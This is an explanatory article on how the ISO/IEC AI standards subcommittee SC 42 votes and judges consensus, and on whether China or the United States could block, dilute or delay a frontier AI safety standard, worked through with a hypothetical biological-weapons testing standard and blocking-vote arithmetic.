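# How the ISO/IEC AI subcommittee (JTC 1/SC 42) reaches decisions, and what China's participation means for frontier AI safety standards

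## What is SC 42, and why does China's place in it matter for AI safety?

SC 42, in full ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, is the international committee that writes standards on artificial intelligence. It is Subcommittee 42 of Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1), the information technology committee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run together. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) defines a standard as a document that sets out requirements or guidelines for a product, service, process or system, or describes its characteristics. Standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them compulsory.

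The United States and China both take part in SC 42, and companies in those two countries build most of the world's most capable AI models. If the committee writes a standard on the severe risks of such models, both countries will be involved. Could either one block or weaken the other's safety proposals, or could it only delay them?

### National bodies and their votes

The members of ISO and IEC are countries, each represented by one organisation, its national body. The United States is represented by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation, and China by the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), which is part of the state. A company, university or ministry that wants a say in SC 42 normally works through its national body. The national body has to weigh domestic interests and then cast a single vote, and a vote from Luxembourg would count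 as much as one from China.

The rules for all this are in the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1 (the Directives). The 21st edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) is the first common rulebook for the two organisations. It replaces the 2024 edition and the separate supplements that ISO, IEC and JTC 1 had each used. The new edition appeared on 1 July 2026 and took effect on 5 October, according to *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント* (濱岡, 2026), a briefing by a Japanese member of the team that maintains the rules. SC 42 has therefore done almost all of its work so far under the older rules.

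A national body can join each committee as a participating member (P-member) or an observing member (O-member). A P-member must vote on every formal ballot and contribute to meetings. If it misses a required ballot and doesn't satisfactorily answer a reminder within four weeks, it becomes an O-member and must wait a year before it can be a P-member again. An O-member receives the documents and may comment and attend meetings, but has no duty to vote.

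Observers can still vote on a draft international standard in its last two ballots, as can every national body in ISO and IEC, including one that never joined the committee. Every national body also has the right to join. The other members of SC 42 therefore cannot keep China out, and if China left, it could still vote in those last two ballots.

Much of the drafting happens in working groups under the subcommittee. P-members and partner organisations appoint the experts in these groups, but most of the experts act in a personal capacity and do not formally represent their country. ISO/IEC recommend that they stay in close contact with the body that appointed them, so in practice their views are less separate from national positions than the formal rules suggest.

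### From Vladivostok and Beijing to 75 countries

JTC 1 created SC 42 in 2017, at a plenary meeting in Vladivostok, and made Wael William Diab of the United States its chair. The boards that manage technical work in ISO and IEC still had to approve the decision, and the ISO board sent comments. SC 42 answered them at its first meeting, in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018, where the members voted to add societal concerns to the work programme and to take over an existing JTC 1 programme on big data. Final ratification followed in May, according to *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025). China has been an active member from the beginning. It hosted that first meeting and supplied the leader of one of the committee's early study groups (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

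The committee has a broad scope, "standardization in the area of Artificial Intelligence", and two tasks. It leads JTC 1's own work on AI, and it guides other ISO and IEC committees whose fields involve AI, such as medical devices, road vehicles and banking. The scope neither mentions nor excludes frontier models or catastrophic risk, so a national body could propose a standard on dangerous capabilities without first having to change the scope.

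SC 42 has grown quickly. In December 2020 ISO listed 31 P-members, 16 O-members, 6 published documents and 22 in development. By September 2025 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 counted 49 P-members and 26 O-members, more than 800 individual experts, 40 published documents and 61 active projects, 17 of them added in the previous year. Its parent committee has more than 4,500 experts and over 3,600 published standards across all of information technology, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026). Not all SC 42 members attend its meetings, however. The hosts of the April 2026 plenary in Singapore expected a little over 35 national bodies, about half of the 75 that were members the autumn before, and some 250 experts.

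Organisations that are not countries can join as liaisons, which lets them contribute without a national vote. The liaisons ISO lists include the European Commission, the OECD, the World Trade Organization, Consumers International and the Partnership on AI.

### Standards, specifications and reports

SC 42 publishes three main kinds of document, and the differences in standing matter for any fight over content.

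An international standard has the most authority. It can contain requirements, which are marked with the word "shall", and national bodies well beyond the committee normally vote on it. A technical specification (TS) can also contain requirements, but only the committee's P-members vote on it. A committee uses a TS when the subject is still developing, or when a draft meant as a full standard has not become one. A technical report (TR) is only for information. ISO/IEC forbid it to contain requirements, recommendations or even permissions, so a report on AI risk gives a developer nothing to comply with. A publicly available specification is for urgent market needs and lasts six years at most.

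Work on a subject can progress from one kind of document to another with more standing. SC 42's work on functional safety, which aims to keep equipment from hurting people when something goes wrong, started with a technical report that the committee approved as a project in 2020 and later published. By September 2025, a joint group with IEC engineers was preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, and had tentatively planned to make the second edition a full international standard. A document can also lose standing during drafting and end up with less than its sponsors wanted.

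### Why a voluntary document carries weight

In practice, ISO/IEC standards acquire force in several ways, which gives states a reason to fight over them.

Trade law is the most formal of them. Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, part of the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, requires a country that needs a technical regulation to base it on the relevant international standard, if one exists or is about to. The country may depart from the standard if following it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective, such as national security or the protection of human health or safety. (The WTO's public summary, *Technical barriers to trade*, uses the milder phrase "strongly encourages".) A WTO committee has also set six principles for writing international standards, including openness, impartiality and consensus,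 and ISO and IEC designed their procedures to meet them. According to Digital Watch's *World Trade Organization*, a growing number of regional trade agreements make these principles mandatory.

Trade law probably has less influence on frontier AI rules than this suggests. The agreement on technical barriers to trade allows exceptions for national security and human safety, and a government can cite both to justify stricter rules on models that could help someone build a weapon. The agreement also may not cover models that customers reach over the internet, because it deals with goods and such a model looks more like a service, which falls under a different WTO agreement. Locks (2023), in slides for a JTC 1 audience, lists both agreements among those that bear on digital products and AI.

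Domestic law and regulation are a second route. ISO and IEC members may adopt any of the two organisations' documents as national standards, which a legislator or regulator can then cite. SC 42 also has a standing arrangement to consider developing projects jointly with JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. MLex reported around the April 2026 plenary that officials in Singapore see technical standard-setting and regulation converging. In People's Daily Overseas Edition's *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* (2026), Fan Kefeng, a deputy director of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, said that EU bodies had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4, a data quality standard whose drafting China led, as a reference for assessing compliance with AI rules. Fan did not name the bodies, and the institute has an interest in the claim.

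SC 42's standards can also affect companies through commerce. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and an independent auditor can certify that a company meets them. SC 42 has since published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the auditors. Singapore's enterprise agency runs an accreditation programme around 42001, according to VietnamPlus' *Singapore pioneers standardisation of generative AI testing*. A hospital or ministry can require a certificate in a tender, and a supplier that wants the contract then has to get one. This doesn't require a law, and I expect it to matter to most companies sooner than a WTO dispute would.

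### What a frontier safety standard would look like

A frontier safety standard covers severe risks from the most capable AI models. For example, one could require developers to test, before releasing a model, whether it gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The standard would set the test method and a threshold, and a developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to add specified safeguards before release.

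SC 42 already has a proposal that covers part of this, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Singapore put forward in April 2026. It deals with benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. Benchmarking means scoring a model on a fixed set of tasks, and red teaming means having testers attack the model to find out what they can make it do. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* presents ISO/IEC 42119-8 as the first international standard of its kind. An agreed method for red teaming would provide the testing in the biological weapons example, but it would not set the threshold or create a duty to act on it.

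China's participation could help or hinder such work. A test method that Chinese developers also accept would cover models that a purely Western standard might not. China has also put effort into these committees. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that Chinese officials claim the lead on 78 such standards across many bodies, including a proposed guideline on the risks of generative AI. SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, notes an official target of taking part in at least 20 international standards by 2026. But China also has a vote and experts in the working groups, which give it the means to object to proposals, and its strategic rivalry with the United States may give it a motive. The United States likewise has the means to object to Chinese proposals, and may have the same motive.

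### Blocking, dilution and delay

An objector could do three different kinds of harm to the biological weapons standard.

Blocking means that no document appears, because the proposal gets too little support to start or the draft fails a later ballot. This is the most visible outcome, and the sponsors can still pursue a national standard, go to a professional body such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, or seek an agreement among the developers.

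Dilution means that a document is published but requires less. The duty to test becomes a recommendation, the threshold disappears, or the whole text is published as a technical report. A diluted standard can do more damage than no standard. A developer could point to its certificate as proof of safety, and a country with stricter rules might have to explain to its trading partners why the international standard was not good enough. ISO and IEC also prohibit a later technical specification from conflicting with an existing international standard. A stricter specification would not necessarily conflict with a weak standard, but its opponents could argue that it did.

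Delay means the full-strength document arrives late. For a standard on the dimensions of a shipping container, two lost years cost money and little else. But a method for testing AI models can be out of date by the time it is published, because the models it was written for are no longer the ones that matter. Delay can also lead to one of the other harms. Under the 2026 rules, a preliminary work item lapses after 24 months, as 濱岡 explains, so enough stalling at that stage means no document is produced. Sponsors tired of waiting may also accept a weaker text to get it finished.

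None of the three outcomes proves bad intent. National bodies vote against proposals they think are premature or badly drafted, compromise wording is often weaker than what either side first wanted, and committees of volunteers are slow even when nobody is trying to delay them. Showing that a rival state had obstructed a safety standard would require knowing who objected, why, and how the text changed as a result.

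## How does a proposal become a standard, and how many votes stop it?

Suppose Canada's national body wants SC 42 to write the biological weapons standard, including its test method, its threshold and its duty to add safeguards. (The proposal and all the votes on it below are imaginary.) Under the 2026 Directives, the proposal normally faces three ballots. P-members first vote on whether to start the work. Experts then write the text and national bodies comment on it, usually without a formal vote. After that, every national body in ISO and IEC can vote on the enquiry draft and again on the final draft.

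A country has only one vote in a joint subcommittee, even if it has separate member organisations in ISO and IEC. Nobody can vote by proxy. The chair has no vote, and no country has a veto.

### Starting the work

The Canadians could begin with a preliminary work item, a stage for subjects that are not yet ready for a standard, such as emerging technologies. Approval requires a simple majority of the P-members voting and does not commit SC 42 to anything further. A sponsor with a good outline can skip this stage.

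A standard formally starts as a new work item proposal (NP). The proposal can come from a national body, the committee's secretariat, another committee, the management boards or chief executives of ISO and IEC, or a partner organisation in category A, the closest class of liaison. A safety organisation could therefore propose a standard without the backing of a government or national body, but it would first need category A status. That status is open only to non-profit bodies with members across the world or a broad region, and two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve it.

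The sponsor must supply a first draft, or at least an outline, and nominate a project leader. It must also show how the work fits the committee's business plan, or explain why it doesn't. Every proposal must now also assess how gender bears on the subject, according to a circular on the new edition (ISO, 2026). The committee's leaders can take about two weeks to review the proposal and may attach comments. The ballot then runs for 12 weeks by default, but the chair can shorten it to eight after consulting the committee manager, the central office and the sponsor.

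The proposal passes if two-thirds of the P-members voting approve it and at least five of the members approving it nominate experts to do the work. (Committees with 16 or fewer P-members need only four, but SC 42 has well over 16.) If enough members approve the proposal but too few nominate experts, the sponsor has two weeks to request a further four-week ballot to collect more nominations. The committee can also ask the management board to accept fewer than five, if it can document that very few members have the necessary expertise. A proposal on testing for dangerous capabilities might qualify for this exception, because few countries have companies that build frontier models or institutes that test them.

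A vote against an NP counts only if the national body justifies it in writing. This requirement is easy to meet because ISO/IEC forbid the secretariat to judge whether the justification is valid. One sentence calling the subject premature is enough.

The five countries also have to keep their experts in the working group. If too few P-members are still represented, the secretariat makes another call for experts. If that fails, the committee's leaders need the management board's permission to continue. A yes vote therefore helps the sponsor less if the country sends nobody useful.

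### Drafting between the ballots

Once SC 42 accepts the proposal, a working group writes the text under the project leader and continues until its members agree. If the Canadians proposed only a test method and later want to add a threshold for safeguards, two-thirds of the P-members voting must confirm the expanded scope. The rule doesn't mention narrowing the scope, so removing a threshold may need only a simple majority, or no committee vote at all, unless it counts as a "significant technical change", which also requires two-thirds. A sponsor that cares about the threshold should therefore include it in the original proposal.

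The secretariat then circulates the text as a committee draft (CD). P-members and O-members have eight weeks to comment, and the chair can extend this to 16. The committee must respond to every comment, and drafts can circulate more than once. The chair decides when there is enough consensus to move on, which does not require unanimity. If consensus is in doubt after a revised draft, the chair can treat approval by two-thirds of the P-members voting as sufficient.

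Two P-members that disagree with a plan to advance a draft can force the committee to discuss it at a meeting, but they cannot stop the draft there. The chair can skip the committee stage if the working group's experts already agree, although ISO/IEC advise against this where it could compromise consensus or quality.

Later ballots are on the whole document, so no country gets a separate vote on the threshold or the list of safeguards. A national body that dislikes one clause has its best chance of removing it during drafting, when it can argue about that clause alone and does not need other countries to join it in blocking the document.

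### The two ballots open to every country

The enquiry draft (DIS) goes to every national body for 12 weeks. To pass, it must meet two tests:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour; and
- no more than one-quarter of all votes cast, by P-members and everyone else, are against.

The final draft (FDIS) goes to the same voters for a six-week ballot and must pass the same tests. ISO/IEC allow no technical changes at that point. If the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes, it skips this ballot and goes directly to publication.

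In both ballots, a national body that votes against must give technical comments. If the comments are not clearly technical, the committee manager must contact the national body within two weeks, and an unresolved disagreement goes to the management board. An objection that a standard serves American interests would probably fail this requirement. But a standard for testing AI models involves dozens of debatable technical choices, so a national body with a political motive could easily find a real technical fault to cite.

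Some votes against a DIS are requests for changes rather than opposition, because a national body isn't allowed to vote yes on the condition that the committee changes something. If it cannot accept the draft as it stands, it has to vote no and list what is wrong. The committee can win over these national bodies by changing the text, but the result may be a weaker text.

### Counting a blocking group

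An NP passes if it gets at least two votes in favour for every vote against. A DIS or FDIS needs the same ratio among P-members, and at least three votes in favour for every one against among all voters.

SC 42 had 49 P-members in September 2025. If all 49 vote on the NP, it takes 17 votes against to stop it, because 16 would leave 33 in favour, which is just over two-thirds. If only the same 49 vote on the DIS, the one-quarter test is the harder one to pass, and 13 votes against stop the draft.

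When national bodies outside the committee also vote, a draft can pass the one-quarter test but fail the two-thirds test. Suppose that 40 P-members and 20 other national bodies vote on the DIS, and that 14 P-members vote against it and everyone else votes in favour. The 14 are only 23% of the 60 votes, so the draft passes the one-quarter test. But only 26 of the 40 P-members (65%) supported it, so it fails the two-thirds test and does not pass.

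Let P be the number of P-members whose votes count and O the number of other national bodies, all voting in favour. P-members stop a DIS if the number voting against exceeds P/3 or (P + O)/4, whichever is smaller. These thresholds are equal when O is a third of P. Below that level, each additional supporter outside the P-members raises the threshold for blocking the draft. Above it, additional outside support makes no difference, because more than a third of the P-members can stop the draft however other national bodies vote.

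The table shows the minimum number of negative votes needed to stop each kind of document. The row for 55 shows the minimums if six of SC 42's observers become P-members.

| P-member votes counted | NP, or publication of a technical specification | DIS or FDIS, if only P-members vote | Technical report or publicly available specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 9 | 7 | 12 |
| 35 | 12 | 9 | 18 |
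| 40 | 14 | 11 | 20 |
| 49 | 17 | 13 | 25 |
| 55 | 19 | 14 | 28 |

If 20 other national bodies also vote on the DIS, all in favour, the number of P-members needed to stop it rises to the figure in the NP column in every row. The last column is higher because reports and publicly available specifications need only a simple majority of the P-members voting. (A tie is not a majority, which is why 20 votes out of 40 are enough.)

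Opponents of a DIS can also find votes outside the committee. If 49 P-members and 20 outsiders vote, 18 votes against are enough to stop it, because that is more than a quarter of the 69. Ten P-members and eight outsiders could therefore stop a DIS that almost 80% of the P-members supported. Only P-members vote on an NP or a technical specification, so outsiders cannot help to block those.

### What abstentions do

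Abstentions aren't counted, so they lower the number of votes needed to stop a proposal. If 19 of the 49 P-members abstain, 11 votes against stop an NP, and eight stop a DIS if only P-members vote on it. With 25 abstentions, the numbers fall to nine and seven.

This gives an opponent an easier way to build a blocking group. Voting against a safety standard may be embarrassing, or may require a technical argument that a small national body has no staff to write, and abstaining avoids both problems. Suppose an opponent has 12 votes against the NP, five short of the number needed at full turnout. If it persuades 14 of the proposal's supporters to abstain, the proposal fails with 23 votes in favour and 12 against. For the DIS, again with no outside votes, 12 opponents would need only two abstentions.

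Abstentions may be common on frontier safety standards even if nobody lobbies for them. ISO/IEC encourage a national body to abstain when it lacks expert input or agreement at home, and many countries have no experts on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The rows for 24 and 35 votes may therefore be more realistic than the row for 49. The modest attendance expected at the April 2026 plenary is further evidence of this, but weak evidence, because a country can vote without attending.

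### Which countries might vote together?

If all 49 P-members voted, China or the United States would need at least 12 allies to stop an enquiry draft and 16 to stop a proposal. Existing political groups of countries give some idea of how hard that would be, though a country's membership in one is poor evidence of how its standards body will vote.

BRICS, the group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, had ten members in early 2025, not counting Saudi Arabia, whose status was unclear. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group led by China and Russia, also had ten. Four countries belonged to both, so the two groups had 16 members between them. If all 16 were P-members of SC 42 and voted against the Canadian proposal, they would be one vote short of the 17 needed to stop it at full turnout. Sixteen votes would be enough to stop an enquiry draft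 if fewer than 64 countries voted on it.

That assumes more unity than these countries are likely to have. India and China are rivals with their own technology industries. The United Arab Emirates builds much of its AI capacity on American chips. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have no obvious reason to vote against safety testing just because China does. A bloc of only governments close to Beijing would probably have far fewer than 16 members, and would need many abstentions to stop a standard.

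The European Union is a larger potential bloc. Each of its 27 member states has its own national body and vote, and all of them apply the AI Act. Seventeen of them could stop an NP if they were P-members and voted against it, and they might do so if it threatened to produce an international standard weaker than European law. If all 27 were P-members and voted for the Canadian proposal, and all 49 P-members voted, its opponents would need 17 of the other 22 countries to stop it. But European standards bodies are separate organisations with different industries behind them, and they don't have to agree.

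The United States could not stop a Chinese proposal with the G7's seven votes alone unless turnout was very low. Seven votes against are enough to reject a DIS only when 27 or fewer votes count.

Opposition might also come from commercial interests rather than alliances, in which case a count of China's allies would miss it. National bodies listen to companies, and a multinational developer can make the same argument through its staff in several countries. If a mandatory test looked expensive or likely to expose trade secrets, American and Chinese companies could both ask their national bodies to vote against it, while countries that only buy AI systems might support it.

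Sponsors and opponents have to do most of their persuading early or in private. While a document is out for ballot or comment, ISO/IEC prohibit formal discussion of it at official meetings and the circulation of positions through their official online tools, but national bodies may still phone each other.

### Joining before a ballot

A national body can become a P-member at any time. It doesn't have to belong to JTC 1 first, and existing members don't vote on its entry. The membership clause sets no waiting period for newcomers and no cut-off date before a ballot.

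Joining matters most for the NP, because outsiders have no vote at that stage. Suppose the 49 P-members would split 33 to 16, just enough for the proposal to pass. One new P-member voting against it would defeat it, 33 to 17. The sponsor could rescue it by recruiting one more supporter, making the vote 34 to 17, exactly two to one. After that, the sponsor would have to recruit two countries for every one that its opponents recruit.

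At the DIS stage, the sponsor has an easier remedy. With 36 P-members in favour and 13 against, the draft narrowly fails the one-quarter test. Three more votes in favour would let it pass, and these could come from any ISO or IEC members without their having to join SC 42.

A P-member's duties are light. An abstention satisfies the duty to vote, and a member counts as inactive only if it both misses two committee meetings in a row and has no expert appointed to the work. A country that joined for one ballot could abstain on everything else and keep its status by appointing an expert or joining an occasional meeting online, which counts as attendance. Working group leaders can have inactive experts removed, so appointing someone who never turns up may not work for long.

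A P-member that loses its status must wait a year before it can return. During that year it cannot vote on an NP or a technical specification. It can still vote on enquiry and final drafts, but its vote counts only in the one-quarter test. A P-member that consistently lacks the expertise to vote can also choose to step down. Its departure does not change the result if it would only have abstained.

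### After a failed ballot

A failed vote rarely ends the matter, because the sponsor usually has somewhere else to go.

If the NP fails, the clause on proposals doesn't stop the sponsor from revising it and trying again. The sponsor can also propose a type of document that needs less support. With 30 votes in favour and 19 against, the Canadian proposal fails, because 61% is less than two-thirds. The same 30 countries could start a technical report on testing for dangerous capabilities and later publish it, since both steps need only a simple majority. They would still need five P-members to provide experts, and the report could not contain requirements.

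If the enquiry draft fails, the chair has four options after consulting the committee's other leaders and the central office:

- put a revised enquiry draft to an eight-week vote;
- return to a committee draft and ask for comments;
- put a revised text to the vote as a technical specification;
- cancel the project, which needs a decision by the committee.

Two P-members that disagree with the chair's choice can again force a discussion at a meeting. If the final draft fails, the committee itself decides whether to send a modified text back to an earlier stage, put it to another final vote, publish a technical specification, or cancel the project.

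A small group of countries can block a full international standard more easily than a technical specification. A specification can contain requirements, and it needs approval from only two-thirds of the P-members voting, with no one-quarter test. Suppose 14 of 49 P-members vote against the enquiry draft and nobody outside the committee votes. The draft fails because 14 is more than a quarter of 49. But the other 35 P-members, or 71%, supported it, and if they vote the same way on the specification, it passes. The specification ballot takes eight weeks. A group of 13 to 16 countries could therefore deny the Canadians a full international standard, but could not stop them from publishing the test, the threshold and the safeguards in a document of lower standing.

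A group of 17 could also stop the specification. To prevent SC 42 from publishing anything on the subject, opponents would need 25 of the 49 votes, enough to defeat a technical report. Blocking the strongest document is much easier than keeping the subject off the committee's programme, so an organised minority is more likely to get the document downgraded than to prevent publication altogether.

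The downgrade can still do harm. A sponsor that expects 13 votes against may weaken the text before the ballot to win some of them over. The official result would then show a comfortable majority, with no sign that the threat of a block had changed the standard.

### What changed on 5 October 2026

Several rules have changed since the old JTC 1 supplement (ISO/IEC, 2024), but the main thresholds have not. An NP still needs two-thirds approval and experts from five countries, while enquiry and final drafts need two-thirds approval with no more than one-quarter of votes against. The blocking numbers above therefore also apply to SC 42's earlier ballots, once adjusted for turnout.

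| Rule | Before 5 October 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the NP ballot to eight weeks | The committee had to pass a resolution | The chair decides after consultation |
| Second NP ballot in JTC 1 | Two JTC 1 P-members could force one | The parent committee only receives a copy |
| Skipping the committee draft | The committee decided | The chair decides |
| Enquiry draft | 8 weeks for translation, then a 12-week vote | 12-week vote |
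| Final draft | 8-week vote | 6-week vote |
| Publicly available specification | Not available in this form to JTC 1 committees | Available, by simple majority |
| Declared abstentions in meeting votes | Part of the total under the JTC 1 voting annex | Not counted |

Opponents of a proposal can no longer use a second NP ballot to block it. Under ISO/IEC's 2024 supplement, any P-member of JTC 1 had four weeks from the start of an SC 42 ballot to request a parallel vote in the parent committee. If two members did so, the proposal needed two-thirds in both committees. The requests were supposed to concern where the work belonged, not its technical merits, but members could then vote on any grounds. Opponents who were short of a third in SC 42 could therefore try to get a third in JTC 1.

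The publicly available specification may matter more. The old supplement excluded it from JTC 1, which used the same name for a different procedure that turns outside specifications into international standards. The new edition's clause on these specifications has no such exclusion. The document can contain requirements, and a simple majority of the P-members voting can both start and publish it. If the Canadians can show an urgent market need, they could try to publish their test, threshold and safeguards this way with 25 votes out of 49, rather than the 33 that an NP requires. If an outside organisation already has a document, the chair can open a ballot on it without a committee vote to start the work. Under the old rules, a minority of 17 to 24 countries could have limited the sponsors to a report without requirements, but it may no longer be able to.

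A publicly available specification cannot conflict with an existing international standard, and the committee must convert it into another type of document within six years or lose it. ISO also notes that a committee can no longer turn a text into one after a failed enquiry or final ballot. JTC 1 committees never had that option. The Canadians would therefore do better to choose this route at the start than to fall back on it after a failed vote. The rule is only two months old, so it is not yet known whether SC 42 will use it for a contested subject.

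The shorter periods also help sponsors, though less. The total default voting and translation time for an NP, an enquiry draft and a final draft has fallen from 40 weeks to 30. The Japanese Standards Association's slides on the changes (JSA, 2026) include the six-week final vote and the optional eight-week NP ballot. Shorter votes also leave less time to consult at home, so small national bodies may abstain more often, which would make a blocking group easier to assemble.

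Projects already under way do not start again. ISO told committees to apply the old rules until 5 October and the new ones from then on, apart from some transitional arrangements. By April 2027, committees must assign every active project to a working group, and every preliminary work item to a working group or a temporary ad hoc group. ISO will cancel projects that have no group by then. There are also new time limits for finishing projects, and a new system for reviewing published standards starts on 1 May 2027. 濱岡 warned in July that the ISO website was still offering the 2024 edition of the rules alongside the new one, so it is worth checking the date on the cover.

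## Who judges consensus, and which countries hold the leading posts?

A committee draft goes to the enquiry ballot when the chair of SC 42 decides that the P-members have reached consensus. The current chair and the committee manager, who runs the secretariat, are both American. The chair would decide whether a Chinese objection to the Canadian standard on biological weapons was serious enough to hold the draft back, and also when a Chinese draft was ready for the ballot.

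### The consensus test

ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement, without "sustained opposition" to substantial issues by any important part of the interests concerned. The committee must also have tried to consider all views and reconcile conflicting arguments. The chair judges whether a draft meets this test after consulting the committee manager and, if necessary, the project leader.

Opposition counts as sustained only if someone has voiced it at a meeting with minutes, so written comments alone may not be enough. It must also be incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed, and an important part of the interests concerned must maintain it.

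This last condition leaves the most room for judgement, because the committee's leaders decide case by case which interests are concerned. An interest could be an industry, consumers, or a partner organisation that has no vote, rather than a country.

Suppose that China and two other P-members object to the threshold in the Canadian draft, and the other 46 accept it. The standard would mainly affect companies that build frontier models, many of which are Chinese. The definition allows the chair to treat developers as the interest concerned, which would make China's objection hard to dismiss. It also allows him to give more weight to the public, on the grounds that a pathogen would endanger everyone, and he could then overrule the objection more easily.

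If the leaders decide that the opposition isn't sustained, they record it and continue with the draft. If it is sustained, they must hear the objectors and try in good faith to resolve their objections, but they don't have to succeed. ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". The leaders also judge whether they can accommodate an objection without losing agreement on the rest of the text.

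A chair who expected accusations of bias could leave a doubtful case to a two-thirds vote of the P-members, though nothing obliges him to.

The consensus test doesn't apply to the enquiry and final ballots, where only the votes count. A country with few allies therefore has good reason to object before those ballots, when the strength of its argument may still matter more than the number of countries that support it.

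A single country has more power over routine business. The committee manager can circulate an uncontroversial question for four weeks and treat silence as approval. If any P-member objects, the manager must withdraw the question and put it to a vote. The objection delays the decision, but the objector can still lose the vote.

SC 42's record from 2024 suggests that it doesn't treat objections as vetoes. The committee passed 34 resolutions in Seoul in April and another 34 near Paris in October, according to its *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) and *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). Ten of the 68 passed despite recorded objections from national bodies. The United Kingdom objected to six, the United States to five and China to none. Six of the ten launched ballots on proposals, three changed deadlines and one started a technical report, so the committee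 wasn't judging any text to be finished.

### Appeals

A national body that disagrees with an SC 42 decision has eight weeks to appeal to JTC 1. It can argue that SC 42 broke the rules, or that the decision is bad for international trade or for a public interest such as safety, health or the environment. An appeal about a proposal or a draft must also raise a question of principle or show a risk to the reputation of ISO or IEC. This requirement should exclude most attempts to reargue a technical point.

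Either side of a dispute could appeal. China might argue that the chair misapplied the consensus test, while Canada might argue that removing the threshold from its draft endangered public safety. Only national bodies can appeal, so a partner organisation would need one to take up its case.

JTC 1's P-members decide the appeal at a meeting or by correspondence. ISO/IEC set no special majority for this, so a simple majority should be enough. In the record of its May 2026 plenary in São Paulo, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists 25 P-members, probably those that attended. They include China, Russia, the United States and many American allies. If those 25 voted on a Chinese appeal, China would need 13 votes. Countries that belong to SC 42 but not to JTC 1 could not vote.

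If JTC 1 supports SC 42, the appellant can take the case to the management board, which hears both sides remotely at its next meeting. The appellant can then appeal to the council, whose decision is final. A country that used all the time available at each level could keep an appeal going for 40 weeks or more.

However, SC 42 must keep working on the draft during an appeal, up to and including the final ballot. An appeal might still delay publication, since this duty ends with that ballot.

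### What each post can do

| Post | Who appoints | Term | Current holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | JTC 1 | No fixed term | ANSI (United States) |
| Chair | The secretariat nominates; two-thirds of JTC 1's P-members voting must approve | Up to six years, with extensions of up to three; nine years in total | Wael William Diab (United States), until the end of 2027 |
| Working group convenor | SC 42 | Up to three years, renewable without limit | Eleven groups, eight countries |
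| Project leader | SC 42, taking the sponsor's nomination into account | Until publication | One for each project |
| Project editor | SC 42, from the members of the group | No fixed term | Twelve countries in the October 2024 list |

ANSI holds the secretariat and supplies the committee manager, Heather Benko. The secretariat draws up agendas, prepares committee drafts and writes the minutes. After each consultation on a draft, it compiles the comments and proposes discussing the text at a meeting, circulating a new version or moving to the enquiry ballot. If a project is very late or lacks support, the secretariat is supposed to suggest cancelling it or publishing another kind of document.

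China would find it difficult to take the secretariat from ANSI. JTC 1 can reallocate it if ANSI gives it up, or if a majority of the JTC 1 P-members who vote decide that ANSI has persistently failed in its duties. That decision is unlikely, because SC 42 won an ISO award in 2023.

The chair mainly controls procedure. Besides judging consensus, he can shorten the ballot on a proposal, skip the committee draft and choose what happens after a failed enquiry ballot. He also has some influence over the agenda. In 2025 Diab designed the template that SC 42's subgroups use for their annual planning, although they can add to it. If a vote is tied, he cannot break the tie, and the members have to keep discussing the question. SC 42 can give its chair instructions. When another subcommittee proposed a testing standard in 2024 that overlapped with SC 42's own work, SC 42 passed a resolution on the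 position its chair and committee manager should take in JTC 1.

Convenors run the working groups, where most of the text is written, and can invite an outside guest to up to two meetings. Working groups operate by consensus, and the convenor usually declares that the experts agree. The convenor cannot adopt a standard or commit SC 42 to anything, because the group only makes recommendations.

The project leader manages a single document, calls meetings about it and normally leads the discussion. Canada would nominate the leader for its own proposal and could expect SC 42 to accept a qualified candidate. The project editor maintains the text and must follow the group's editing instructions. If SC 42 appoints no editor, the leader does both jobs. SC 42's 2024 resolutions name editors rather than leaders for new projects, so its public records show who maintains the text more clearly than who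 manages the work.

A sponsor also has some choice over which convenor it gets, because the proposal form names a working group. National bodies either accept that group or suggest another when they vote. The Canadians would probably choose the joint group on testing or the group on trustworthiness, neither of which China convenes.

### Can anyone enforce neutrality?

ISO and IEC require the secretariat, chair, convenors, project leaders and project editors all to act "in a purely international capacity", which means putting aside their national positions. The chair therefore cannot also be a delegate of his own country in SC 42, but there is no such ban for convenors or editors.

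Biased decisions can look like ordinary ones. A convenor might give an objection ten minutes at the end of a long meeting, or an editor might choose the weaker of two phrases that fit the group's instructions. Proving that either acted for national reasons would be very difficult.

Some officers also depend on their national body. A convenor needs its confirmation, so one who regularly upset it might not get another term. The pressure may be stronger in China, where the national body is part of the state, but an American convenor also needs ANSI's confirmation. Employers may also put pressure on officers. SC 42's lists give each officer's national body but not their employer, so they don't show how many work for companies with an interest in the result.

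Everyone involved must follow the ISO and IEC codes of conduct, and there are remedies for serious misconduct. SC 42 can replace a convenor or approve a new project leader, and a P-member can appeal if the committee breaks the rules. The chair is harder to remove because the clause on chairs has no procedure for dismissing one mid-term. JTC 1 can refuse to extend the chair's term, but that decision may be years away.

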